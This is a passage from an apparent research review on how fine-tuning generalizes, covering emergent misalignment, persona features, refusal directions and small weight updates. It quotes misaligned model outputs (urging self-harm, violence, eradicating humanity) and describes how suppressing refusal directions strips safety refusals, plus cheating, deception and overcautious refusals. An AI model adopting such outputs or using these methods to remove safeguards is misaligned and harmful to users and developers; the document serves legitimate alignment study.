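Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

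This dataset changed more than how the model wrote code, which suggests that post-training can teach more than narrow habits. To test whether the security flaws were responsible, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write both a secure and an insecure reply to each of the original requests, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the secure replies and another on the insecure ones (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Only the copy trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

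They got similar results with advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong reply caused broad misalignment, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Training on the correct replies did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

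How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the data and the training settings. According to Wang and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a rate of 40% for models with as few as 14 billion weights. The paper also produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which is a very small change to a model's weights. But when Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code, the average rate on eight of Betley and colleagues' questions was 0.00.

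### Selecting a character

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that each tend to be active on a recognizable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad replies and increased each one in the original model to see its effect.

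Ten features affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

The researchers infer that GPT-4o learned to write many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more likely, and this strengthens their other habits too. Reinforcement learning gave similar results, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad replies made it broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character,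 such as a "bad boy persona".

Marks and colleagues propose a general version of this account, the persona selection model, in which training an assistant on a reply makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In a stranger example they cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

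Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful programmer leaves a serious flaw in 5% of programs and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 10. If those odds started at one in a million, six insecure programs would raise them to 1 to 1. But if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would hardly change.

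Experiments fit this prediction. Marks and colleagues report that when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, a model trained on the same code doesn't become broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the account because the replies are the same and only what they imply about the writer has changed. The account is less useful for predicting the effect of a new dataset, because an incompetent programmer also writes insecure code, and it's hard to say in advance which character a model will adopt.

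### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine and otherwise behave normally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that this narrow behavior is harder to learn than general misalignment. According to a summary in the post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss in their experiments. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution also did better on measures of efficiency and stability.

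If every training question is medical and every reply is harmful, "give harmful advice" fits the data just as well as the narrower rule "give harmful advice if the question is about medicine". Nothing in the data rewards the model for learning the narrower rule's extra condition. The toy refusal dataset had the same problem, but there the model could become too narrow or too cautious, whereas here it becomes too broad.

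Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and clearly better behavior on other subjects than the other. The differences they found shrank as they sampled more replies, as chance differences would. In most cases, the more closely a model fitted the bad data, the more misaligned it became on other subjects. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and varying the learning rate is only one way to look for a narrow solution.

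The two accounts are compatible. A malicious character that the model already represents may be exactly what makes the general lesson easy to learn.

This may also help explain why refusals often spread less than bad advice. Refusal training has to teach a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which the model may draw in the wrong place, whereas a dataset in which every reply is bad requires no boundary. This is speculative, but it fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who mixed good and bad replies and found misalignment only when at least 25% of the health replies or 75% of the code replies were bad.

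### How broad is the change?

Emergent misalignment is uneven. Zhang and colleagues scored replies from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless) and give an example where the scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a pattern in where the harmful replies appear. They tested twelve combinations of model and bad dataset on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a harmful reply was possible. For each prompt x they calculated a distance

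d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ),

where a(x) is the original model's activation at the end of the prompt and μ is the average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. The distance is zero if the two point in the same direction.

Even in this well-known example of broad generalization, the effect weakens as prompts become less like the training data. After fine-tuning, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the reply was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

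The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts. The researchers grouped up to 20 prompts with similar distances and averaged their scores before calculating the correlation, which removes a lot of noise. They also reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Similarity to the test questions can't fully explain this. Turning advice into code makes it less like those questions, but misalignment also fell when they turned code into advice.

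They argue that these results count against the character account, because a change of character should show up everywhere. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, they found no consistent link between distance and harmfulness. I don't think this comparison settles the matter. In Olmo 3.1, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil instructions (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A character learned from medical questions might also appear most strongly in conversations that resemble them.

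Another of their experiments is better evidence against a single evil character. They trained one copy of Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and found a direction in each copy's activations associated with its misalignment. Removing the medical copy's own direction reduced its misaligned replies from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from the medical copy raised them to 15.3%. Different kinds of bad data apparently change a model in different ways. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

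### Misalignment or damage?

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a confused model may give bad answers even if its values haven't changed. To distinguish lost capability from changed values, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items on eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers excluded items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, discarded incoherent replies, and tested mathematics, knowledge and instruction following separately.

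If r is the share of replies that show a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, the benchmark reports

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

Δ is the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise in deception from 50% to 70% gives Δ = 0.4. The table shows the average Δ over all eight behaviors and 13 bad datasets for four of the eight models.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (percentage points) |
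|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Some of Ministral's apparent misalignment may come from damage to its general abilities. Llama lost little ability, though, and still became considerably more misaligned. Training the models on good replies to the same prompts had almost no effect on the eight behaviors, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain emergent misalignment. Models vary greatly in how susceptible they are, with no clear relationship to size. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it unchanged, which may explain its score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

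The benchmark also detected changes that the usual eight questions missed. Training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions but 0.18 for discrimination on the benchmark. A developer who relied on the questions alone would have concluded that this training had no wider effect.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how stable the effect is. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe replies were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

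This casts some doubt on earlier reports of easy recovery. Wang and colleagues had reduced misalignment to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code, and nearly eliminated it with a similar amount of correct health advice. It is unclear whether a difference in length contributed to those results. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one dataset, and they reproduced emergent misalignment, so their results cast more doubt on quick repair than on the effect itself.

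### Does bad training only undo good training?

Bad behavior might spread because fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that lost its safety training this way would behave more like a base model across many subjects. Emergent misalignment would then show that safety training is easy to erase, but it would be little evidence about whether post-training can teach anything broad.

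There is some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, even though writing popular chemistry answers is little sign of a malicious character. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the upvoted ones.

They also compared misaligned models with the corresponding pretrained model, question by question. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so a misaligned model tended to do worse on questions where the pretrained model did badly. Activations from before the fine-tuning, in either the pretrained or the post-trained model, could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after it. Some of what looks new in a misaligned model may therefore predate the fine-tuning.

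Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues report in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in specific areas, such as cybersecurity, can cause emergent misalignment in other areas.

But forgetting can't explain everything. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to forget. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, mostly in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning. It could still have forgotten how to be a helpful assistant, but the copies trained on correct advice had just as much opportunity to forget and remained aligned.

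Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The misaligned models that Rao and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but the fine-tuning had no strong effect on how they handled StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests. If the fine-tuning had simply erased safety training, refusals should have been among the first behaviors to disappear.

Safety training did offer some protection in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where models without it became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies.

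### Beneficial behavior from health conversations

Good behavior that spreads would be harder to attribute to forgetting. Training on ethical advice to users had already improved Claude Sonnet 4's behavior with tools, and OpenAI tested the idea on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about serious risks and fairness. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 subject areas, with criteria for judging each reply. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim and describes the remaining evidence accurately. In another, a warehouse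 manager wants brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes. The best reply avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change.

These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The table compares the results with those of a baseline model that got the same amount of training, all on the standard mixture.

| The 5% of special data | Reward | Tests | Result |
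|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 outside health | 17 improved, average gain 11.3 points |
| All 12 areas | Beneficial traits | 53 on alignment, safety and health | 44 improved, average gain 9.1 points |
| All areas except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Improved |
| All 12 areas | General helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

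The health-only model is the best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Fourteen of its 17 improvements and one of its two declines were statistically significant. Its 3.7-point gain on questions adapted from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment could easily have been chance.

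The last row of the table helps to identify the cause. This model trained on the same conversations as the second one, but the reward favored general helpfulness and following instructions. It had no significant gains, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on 7 of the same 10 tests. Exposure to ethically difficult conversations was therefore not enough. (The researchers ran this control with all 12 areas, not with health alone.)

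The health data covered a narrow subject, but the training rewarded behavior that also applies elsewhere. A model that learns to retract an unsupported medical claim could apply the same honesty when it fails a coding task. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and tests may depend on shared traits, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. That position is reasonable, but it means the training and tests are more alike than the phrase "from health to coding" suggests.

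Some of the gain may also reflect the baseline getting worse. The researchers compared their models with one given additional ordinary reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat or deceive. Preventing that harm would still be useful to a developer, but this explanation would weaken the claim that the special data taught new behavior.

### Checking the gains

Of the 44 improvements in the multi-domain experiment, 30 were statistically significant. Performance fell significantly on 3 of the 53 tests. The researchers found no loss of ability, and the model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a difficult software engineering test.

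The model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats. A check on whether this explained the gains used only cases where neither model refused. The model's average score on 20 tests was still 11 points higher.

That average overstates how broadly the training generalized, because seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was only about 6 points. The gain almost disappeared for deception in written reasoning (−0.3 points) and for scheming (+0.2). Refusals may account for much of the improvement on those two tests, though refusing is sometimes the right response.

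Another possibility is that the model became better at recognizing tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT use, which contains fewer clues that the model is being tested. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The benefit extends to realistic conversations but is much smaller there, perhaps because some of the gain elsewhere came from recognizing the tests or because the artificial tests left more room for improvement.

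Jagadeesh and colleagues also asked whether alignment behaves like a single quantity. If it did, an unusually honest model should also be unlikely to cheat or flatter users. They compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. This is above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 expected if the tests were unrelated, but still very weak. The average correlation fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for differences in general ability.

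These correlations don't contradict the training results, because scores on different tests can vary mostly independently across existing models and still change in response to the same new training. But the correlations are a reason to be careful with broad claims, since a model's score on one alignment test tells us little about its score on another.

### Does the good behavior last?

If training strengthens a good character, bad training should displace it less easily. The researchers first tried prompts that told the models to give careless and misleading medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 39.5% to 14.4%, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell from 45.5% to 33.6%. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trained model had not just become worse at following prompts.

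Next, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which often causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Test | No reinforcement learning beforehand | Beneficial-trait training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 35 | 31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 30 | 21 |
| Misalignment | 36 | 8 |
| Alignment questions | 46 | 7 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 27 | 16 |

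Both models became much worse at giving health advice, which is what the new data taught. The damage outside health was far smaller in the model with beneficial-trait training. This looks like an improvement over the documents about well-behaved AIs that Tice and colleagues used, which had not prevented emergent misalignment.

But this comparison has a serious confound. The first model had gone through no reinforcement learning at this stage, while the second had gone through a great deal, only 5% of it on beneficial traits. Any long reinforcement learning run might make a model's behavior harder to change, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning the baseline from their other experiments, which had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, would have shown whether the beneficial data mattered.

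### Broad, but hard to predict

These experiments refute the claim that post-training always has narrow effects. A few thousand bad replies about one subject can change how a model answers questions about others, and rewards for good behavior in health conversations can reduce cheating in code. The experiments are also further evidence against a strict version of the coverage explanation. Broad effects would be normal under the character account, because a character has habits that apply to almost any subject.

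The weaker claim, that post-trained behavior often generalizes narrowly, still holds. The failures with past-tense requests, tools and robots remain, and emergent misalignment weakens as prompts get further from the training data or change format. Developers can't yet reliably predict which training will have broad effects. Eight other models trained on the same insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious scored 0.00 for misalignment on the usual questions, while training on good chemistry answers made some models worse.

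Even small changes to a prompt can greatly change how harmful a misaligned model's replies are. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. They tried 200 such additions and sampled 30 replies to each version. In four misaligned models, the average harmfulness of the replies to a question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the tokens. The distance measure that worked well for different questions barely predicted these changes. A more detailed measure, fitted to the models' earlier replies, predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

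This unpredictability is a bigger problem for good behavior than for bad. A harmful change is serious even if it reaches only some settings, but developers need good behavior in nearly all of them. OpenAI's multi-domain experiment did not specifically train good behavior during tool use. The rate of deceptive tool use still fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, so the training had clearly carried over to tools, but the model was still deceptive in most cases.

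## Small, sparse and low-rank weight changes

Post-training often makes only small changes to a model's weights. These changes might affect only inputs like the ones used to make them, so post-trained behavior might also fail in new settings for this reason. But "small" can mean at least four things, and none of them determines how broadly a change applies.

### Four kinds of small change

Much of a language model consists of matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Let W be one of these matrices before post-training and W + ΔW the same matrix afterwards. The change ΔW can be small in norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can be sparse, with most of its entries zero. It can have low rank, which makes it the sum of a few matrices, each the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. Post-training might also change only a few of the model's layers.

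A change can be small in one of these ways and large in another. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Adding 0.001 to every entry changes all of them, but the change has rank 1 because all its rows are identical. Adding 0.001 only along the diagonal changes about 0.02% of the entries, but this change has rank 4,096, the highest possible.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

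*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

The reinforcement learning updates were sparse, but they were nearly full-rank and spread across all the layers. In the four models whose update ranks the researchers measured, the average rank was above 99% of the maximum. Nearly every matrix in every layer changed, apart from some small normalization components.

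The researchers then repeated the training of two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models had almost the same weights as the originals and did at least as well on every test, so training the other weights had contributed very little.

The sparsity seems to depend mainly on how familiar the training text is to the model, not on reinforcement learning itself. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers from the model's own distribution left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar replies left about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference to the sparsity.

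Rounding also exaggerates the sparsity. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, training computed a change for about 99% of the weights at every step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same.

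Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure designed for this format and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so few weights appear to change partly because most changes are too small to survive rounding. Rounding doesn't fully explain the sparsity, though, because separate runs from the same starting model changed overlapping sets of weights more often than chance would predict.

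### Safety training as a thin addition

Most of those measurements concern training in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The idea that safety training changes a model only superficially comes from other experiments, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a "wrapper", a small transformation of what the model already computes. They trained small models to count letters, then fine-tuned them to count the b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a's. Models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning learned to count the a's and add one. Given a string with three a's and seven b's, these models would answer four. Disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting of a's.

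This wrapper was small and narrow, but it was narrow because it relied on the wrong letter. The models learned to count b's in any string when counting b's had been common in pretraining and some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. How broadly the new behavior generalized depended on which existing ability the fine-tuning used.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 2's chat models that matter for refusals but not for general ability. These parts made up about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks when they divided the weight matrices into simple patterns. Disabling them removed most refusals and left general ability mostly intact.

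Three percent of a 7-billion-weight model is still about 200 million weights. The search was also designed to exclude weights that the model needs for both safety and other tasks. Recognizing that a request describes fraud, for example, takes general knowledge as well as safety training, so a refusal depends on more than that 3%.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the mechanism is much smaller still. For each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights, they computed many candidate directions by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones at different layers and token positions. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it largely stopped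 them from refusing harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

More than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in every model tested, and any positive mixture of them also controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

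However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

Refusal therefore involves more than one direction, though still very few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. Refusal can still be broad, because a single direction affects responses to requests about topics as different as hacking, defamation and yoga.

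### What a rank-one change can do

The smallest possible change in rank shows why size and breadth are separate. A rank-one change to W is the product of a column u and a row v. For an input x, the layer's new output is

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v · x).

The change adds u, scaled by v · x, to the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, u and v together have 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% of the matrix's entries. But the change affects the output for every input where v · x isn't zero.

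Suppose x has only two components. The first is 1 if the request is harmful, the second is 1 if the setting looks like a chat, and each is otherwise 0. Let u push the model toward refusal, and suppose the model refuses when v · x is above 0.9. The table compares two possible values of v.

| Request | x | v = (1, 0) | v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in chat | (1, 1) | 1.0, refuses | 1.4, refuses |
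| Harmful, in a browser | (1, 0) | 1.0, refuses | 0.6, complies |
| Harmless, in chat | (0, 1) | 0, complies | 0.8, complies |
| Harmless, in a browser | (0, 0) | 0, complies | 0, complies |

The two changes have the same rank and norm and behave identically in chat, but only the first carries over to the browser. The change that carries over is also the sparser one, because the zero in v leaves one column of the matrix untouched.

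Real activations have thousands of components, and v · x is almost never exactly zero, so even a rank-one change slightly affects nearly every input. How broadly it changes behavior in practice depends on which inputs make v · x large enough to matter. Later layers can also amplify the change for some inputs and cancel it for others.

The rank of a weight change limits how varied its effects can be. A rank-one change moves a layer's output along the same line for every input. It could make a model more cautious everywhere, but it would be a poor way to teach twenty unrelated skills.

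### Tiny updates with broad effects

Emergent misalignment confirms that very small weight changes can have broad effects. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-one adapter, using a standard technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added matrix. Rao and colleagues reproduced the result in Qwen2.5 14B, both with one rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. A rank-one adapter for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 numbers, less than a millionth of the number of weights in a 14B model.

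According to Rao and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop similar directions for misalignment. This may hold mainly for similar datasets, since Li and colleagues found that the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were not interchangeable.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such an adapter adds. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to always pick the riskier of two options, without labeling the options as risky, and it then described itself as risk-seeking. They put an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each token, both in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. The adapter had learned something close to adding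 a constant vector, which affects unrelated text as much as text like the training examples, although it could have learned to respond differently to different inputs.

Their experiments also test whether a larger or less restricted update generalizes further when the data stay the same. In the risk task, an adapter on one well-chosen layer did about as well as adapters on all the layers. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, and then had to describe the function. Adapters on every layer almost completely failed, while a single adapter in an early layer succeeded. The researchers suggest that the smaller update avoided overfitting. The experiments cover only one model and a few unusual tasks, but this result is the opposite of what the weight-change explanation predicts.

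A broad change in behavior doesn't require changing a model's weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produced broad misalignment by adding one vector to a model's activations. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, and in Qwen3.5 27B, adding the vector at layers 24 and 25 of 64 had almost no effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only such vectors with reinforcement learning, and in nearly all cases this improved math performance about as much as training the whole model.

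### Easy to remove, but not necessarily narrow

Much of the evidence that safety training is shallow concerns how easily someone can disable it. That ease is a serious problem for developers who release their models' weights, but it doesn't show that the training applies in only a few settings. Training could affect a model's behavior in every setting and still be easy to disable.

Conversely, a broad behavior that depends on few directions can be hard to edit out. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same replies through an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5 14B twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the directions overlapped heavily between subjects. The model therefore had a fairly general representation of a reckless speaker before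 any harmful fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's replies to other questions misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the reckless-speaker directions throughout fine-tuning, none of the replies were misaligned, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the original model without fine-tuning made as many as 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

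Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the tendency out of the weights after training, and all failed. The edits were similar, so a different kind might work. Blocking the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, which would be a broader effect than preventing misalignment. All the measurements come from one model.

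### How pretraining affects the spread of refusals

If breadth depends on which inputs activate a weight change, it should also depend on how pretraining has organized those inputs. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) tested this in very small two-layer models. The models learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, and had to infer which one from four examples in the prompt.

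One group of models was trained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout pretraining. The other group started with 90% of one task and 10% of the other and moved gradually to equal amounts. All 100 models in the second group learned both tasks well, compared with 22 of 100 in the first. The rest of the study used only the successful models.

They then trained each model to refuse one of the tasks and keep doing the other. In the group with balanced pretraining, refusals spread to the task the model was supposed to keep, especially early in fine-tuning. In the group with the changing mixture, refusals mostly stayed on the intended task. Both groups had the same kind of refusal training, so the difference came from pretraining.

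The difference arose because balanced pretraining had led the models to use one internal pathway for both tasks, and the refusal training used that same pathway. Disabling the second layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, reduced the balanced group's accuracy to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the other group, accuracy fell to 2.1% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on copying the last.

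In a second experiment, models learned an artificial language with rules, such as that anyone named Bob must be a builder. Some models saw few violations early in pretraining and many later, while others saw a constant share throughout. Fine-tuning on correct sentences nearly eliminated violations in the text that both groups wrote freely, so ordinary samples didn't reveal a difference between them. But on prompts designed to trigger a specific rule, the models that had seen a constant share were more likely to break it. As in the first experiment, the same fine-tuning produced more reliable behavior in some models than in others.

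For refusals in large models, developers would presumably want harmful requests to use the same pathway in chat and in a browser, and harmless requests to use a different one. No one knows whether pretraining can be arranged this way. Bruijns and colleagues caution that the effect may differ in models that learn a very wide range of tasks.

### Would a larger update help?

A small norm could still cause some failures. In the toy example, the narrower change pushes the model toward refusing the harmful browser request, but too weakly, since 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.9. Real models may behave similarly when they use tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusals in that setting required a stronger harm signal.

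Doubling the narrower change would raise the score for the harmful browser request to 1.2, and the model would refuse it. But the score for a harmless chat request would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, so the model would refuse that too. Joad and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they strengthened refusal directions in real models. To extend refusals to the browser without making the model refuse harmless chat requests, training has to change what v responds to. A larger update on the same chat data creates no pressure for that change.

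## Copying a safe and an unsafe teacher: is safe behavior harder to generalize?

Better data, deeper refusals and different weight changes are all ways to improve training, but safe behavior might also be harder to generalize in itself. Slutzky and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents. One agent learned to copy a safe teacher, which avoids dangers or copes with them while doing its tasks, and the other learned to copy an unsafe teacher, which does the same tasks but ignores the dangers. Both agents then faced tasks they had not seen in training.

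The researchers measured how far each agent's actions differed from what its teacher would have done. Comparing the agents' success at the tasks could have been misleading, because acting safely can itself lower performance. For example, a safe route around an obstacle is longer even if the agent flies it perfectly.

### How sharply the right action changes

An agent that has seen some tasks has to guess what to do in the tasks between them, which is easier if similar tasks call for similar actions. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a function can change. For a function f of one variable, it is the smallest number L such that

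|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

for every a and b.

Suppose a drone has a pillar straight ahead and has to fly to a target x meters to the right of straight ahead (negative x means left). The target is always between 0.1 and 2 meters to one side. An unsafe teacher ignores the pillar and turns 10x degrees, while a safe teacher has to turn 20 degrees toward whichever side the target is on. Moving the target from x = −0.1 to x = 0.1 changes the unsafe teacher's angle by 2 degrees and the safe teacher's by 40. The Lipschitz constants are 10 for the unsafe teacher and 40/0.2 = 200 for the safe one.

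If each student has seen only the targets at −1 and 1, it might interpolate linearly between the two angles it learned. For a target at 0.5, the unsafe student would then turn 5 degrees, like its teacher. The safe student would turn 10 degrees instead of 20 and might hit the pillar, although it copied its teacher perfectly on both training tasks.

More training tasks can overcome a high constant L, but the number needed may be very large. In the worst case, learning a function of d variables to within an error ε takes a number of examples proportional to (L/ε)^d. With three variables, a constant ten times as large can require a thousand times as many examples.

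### The theorem

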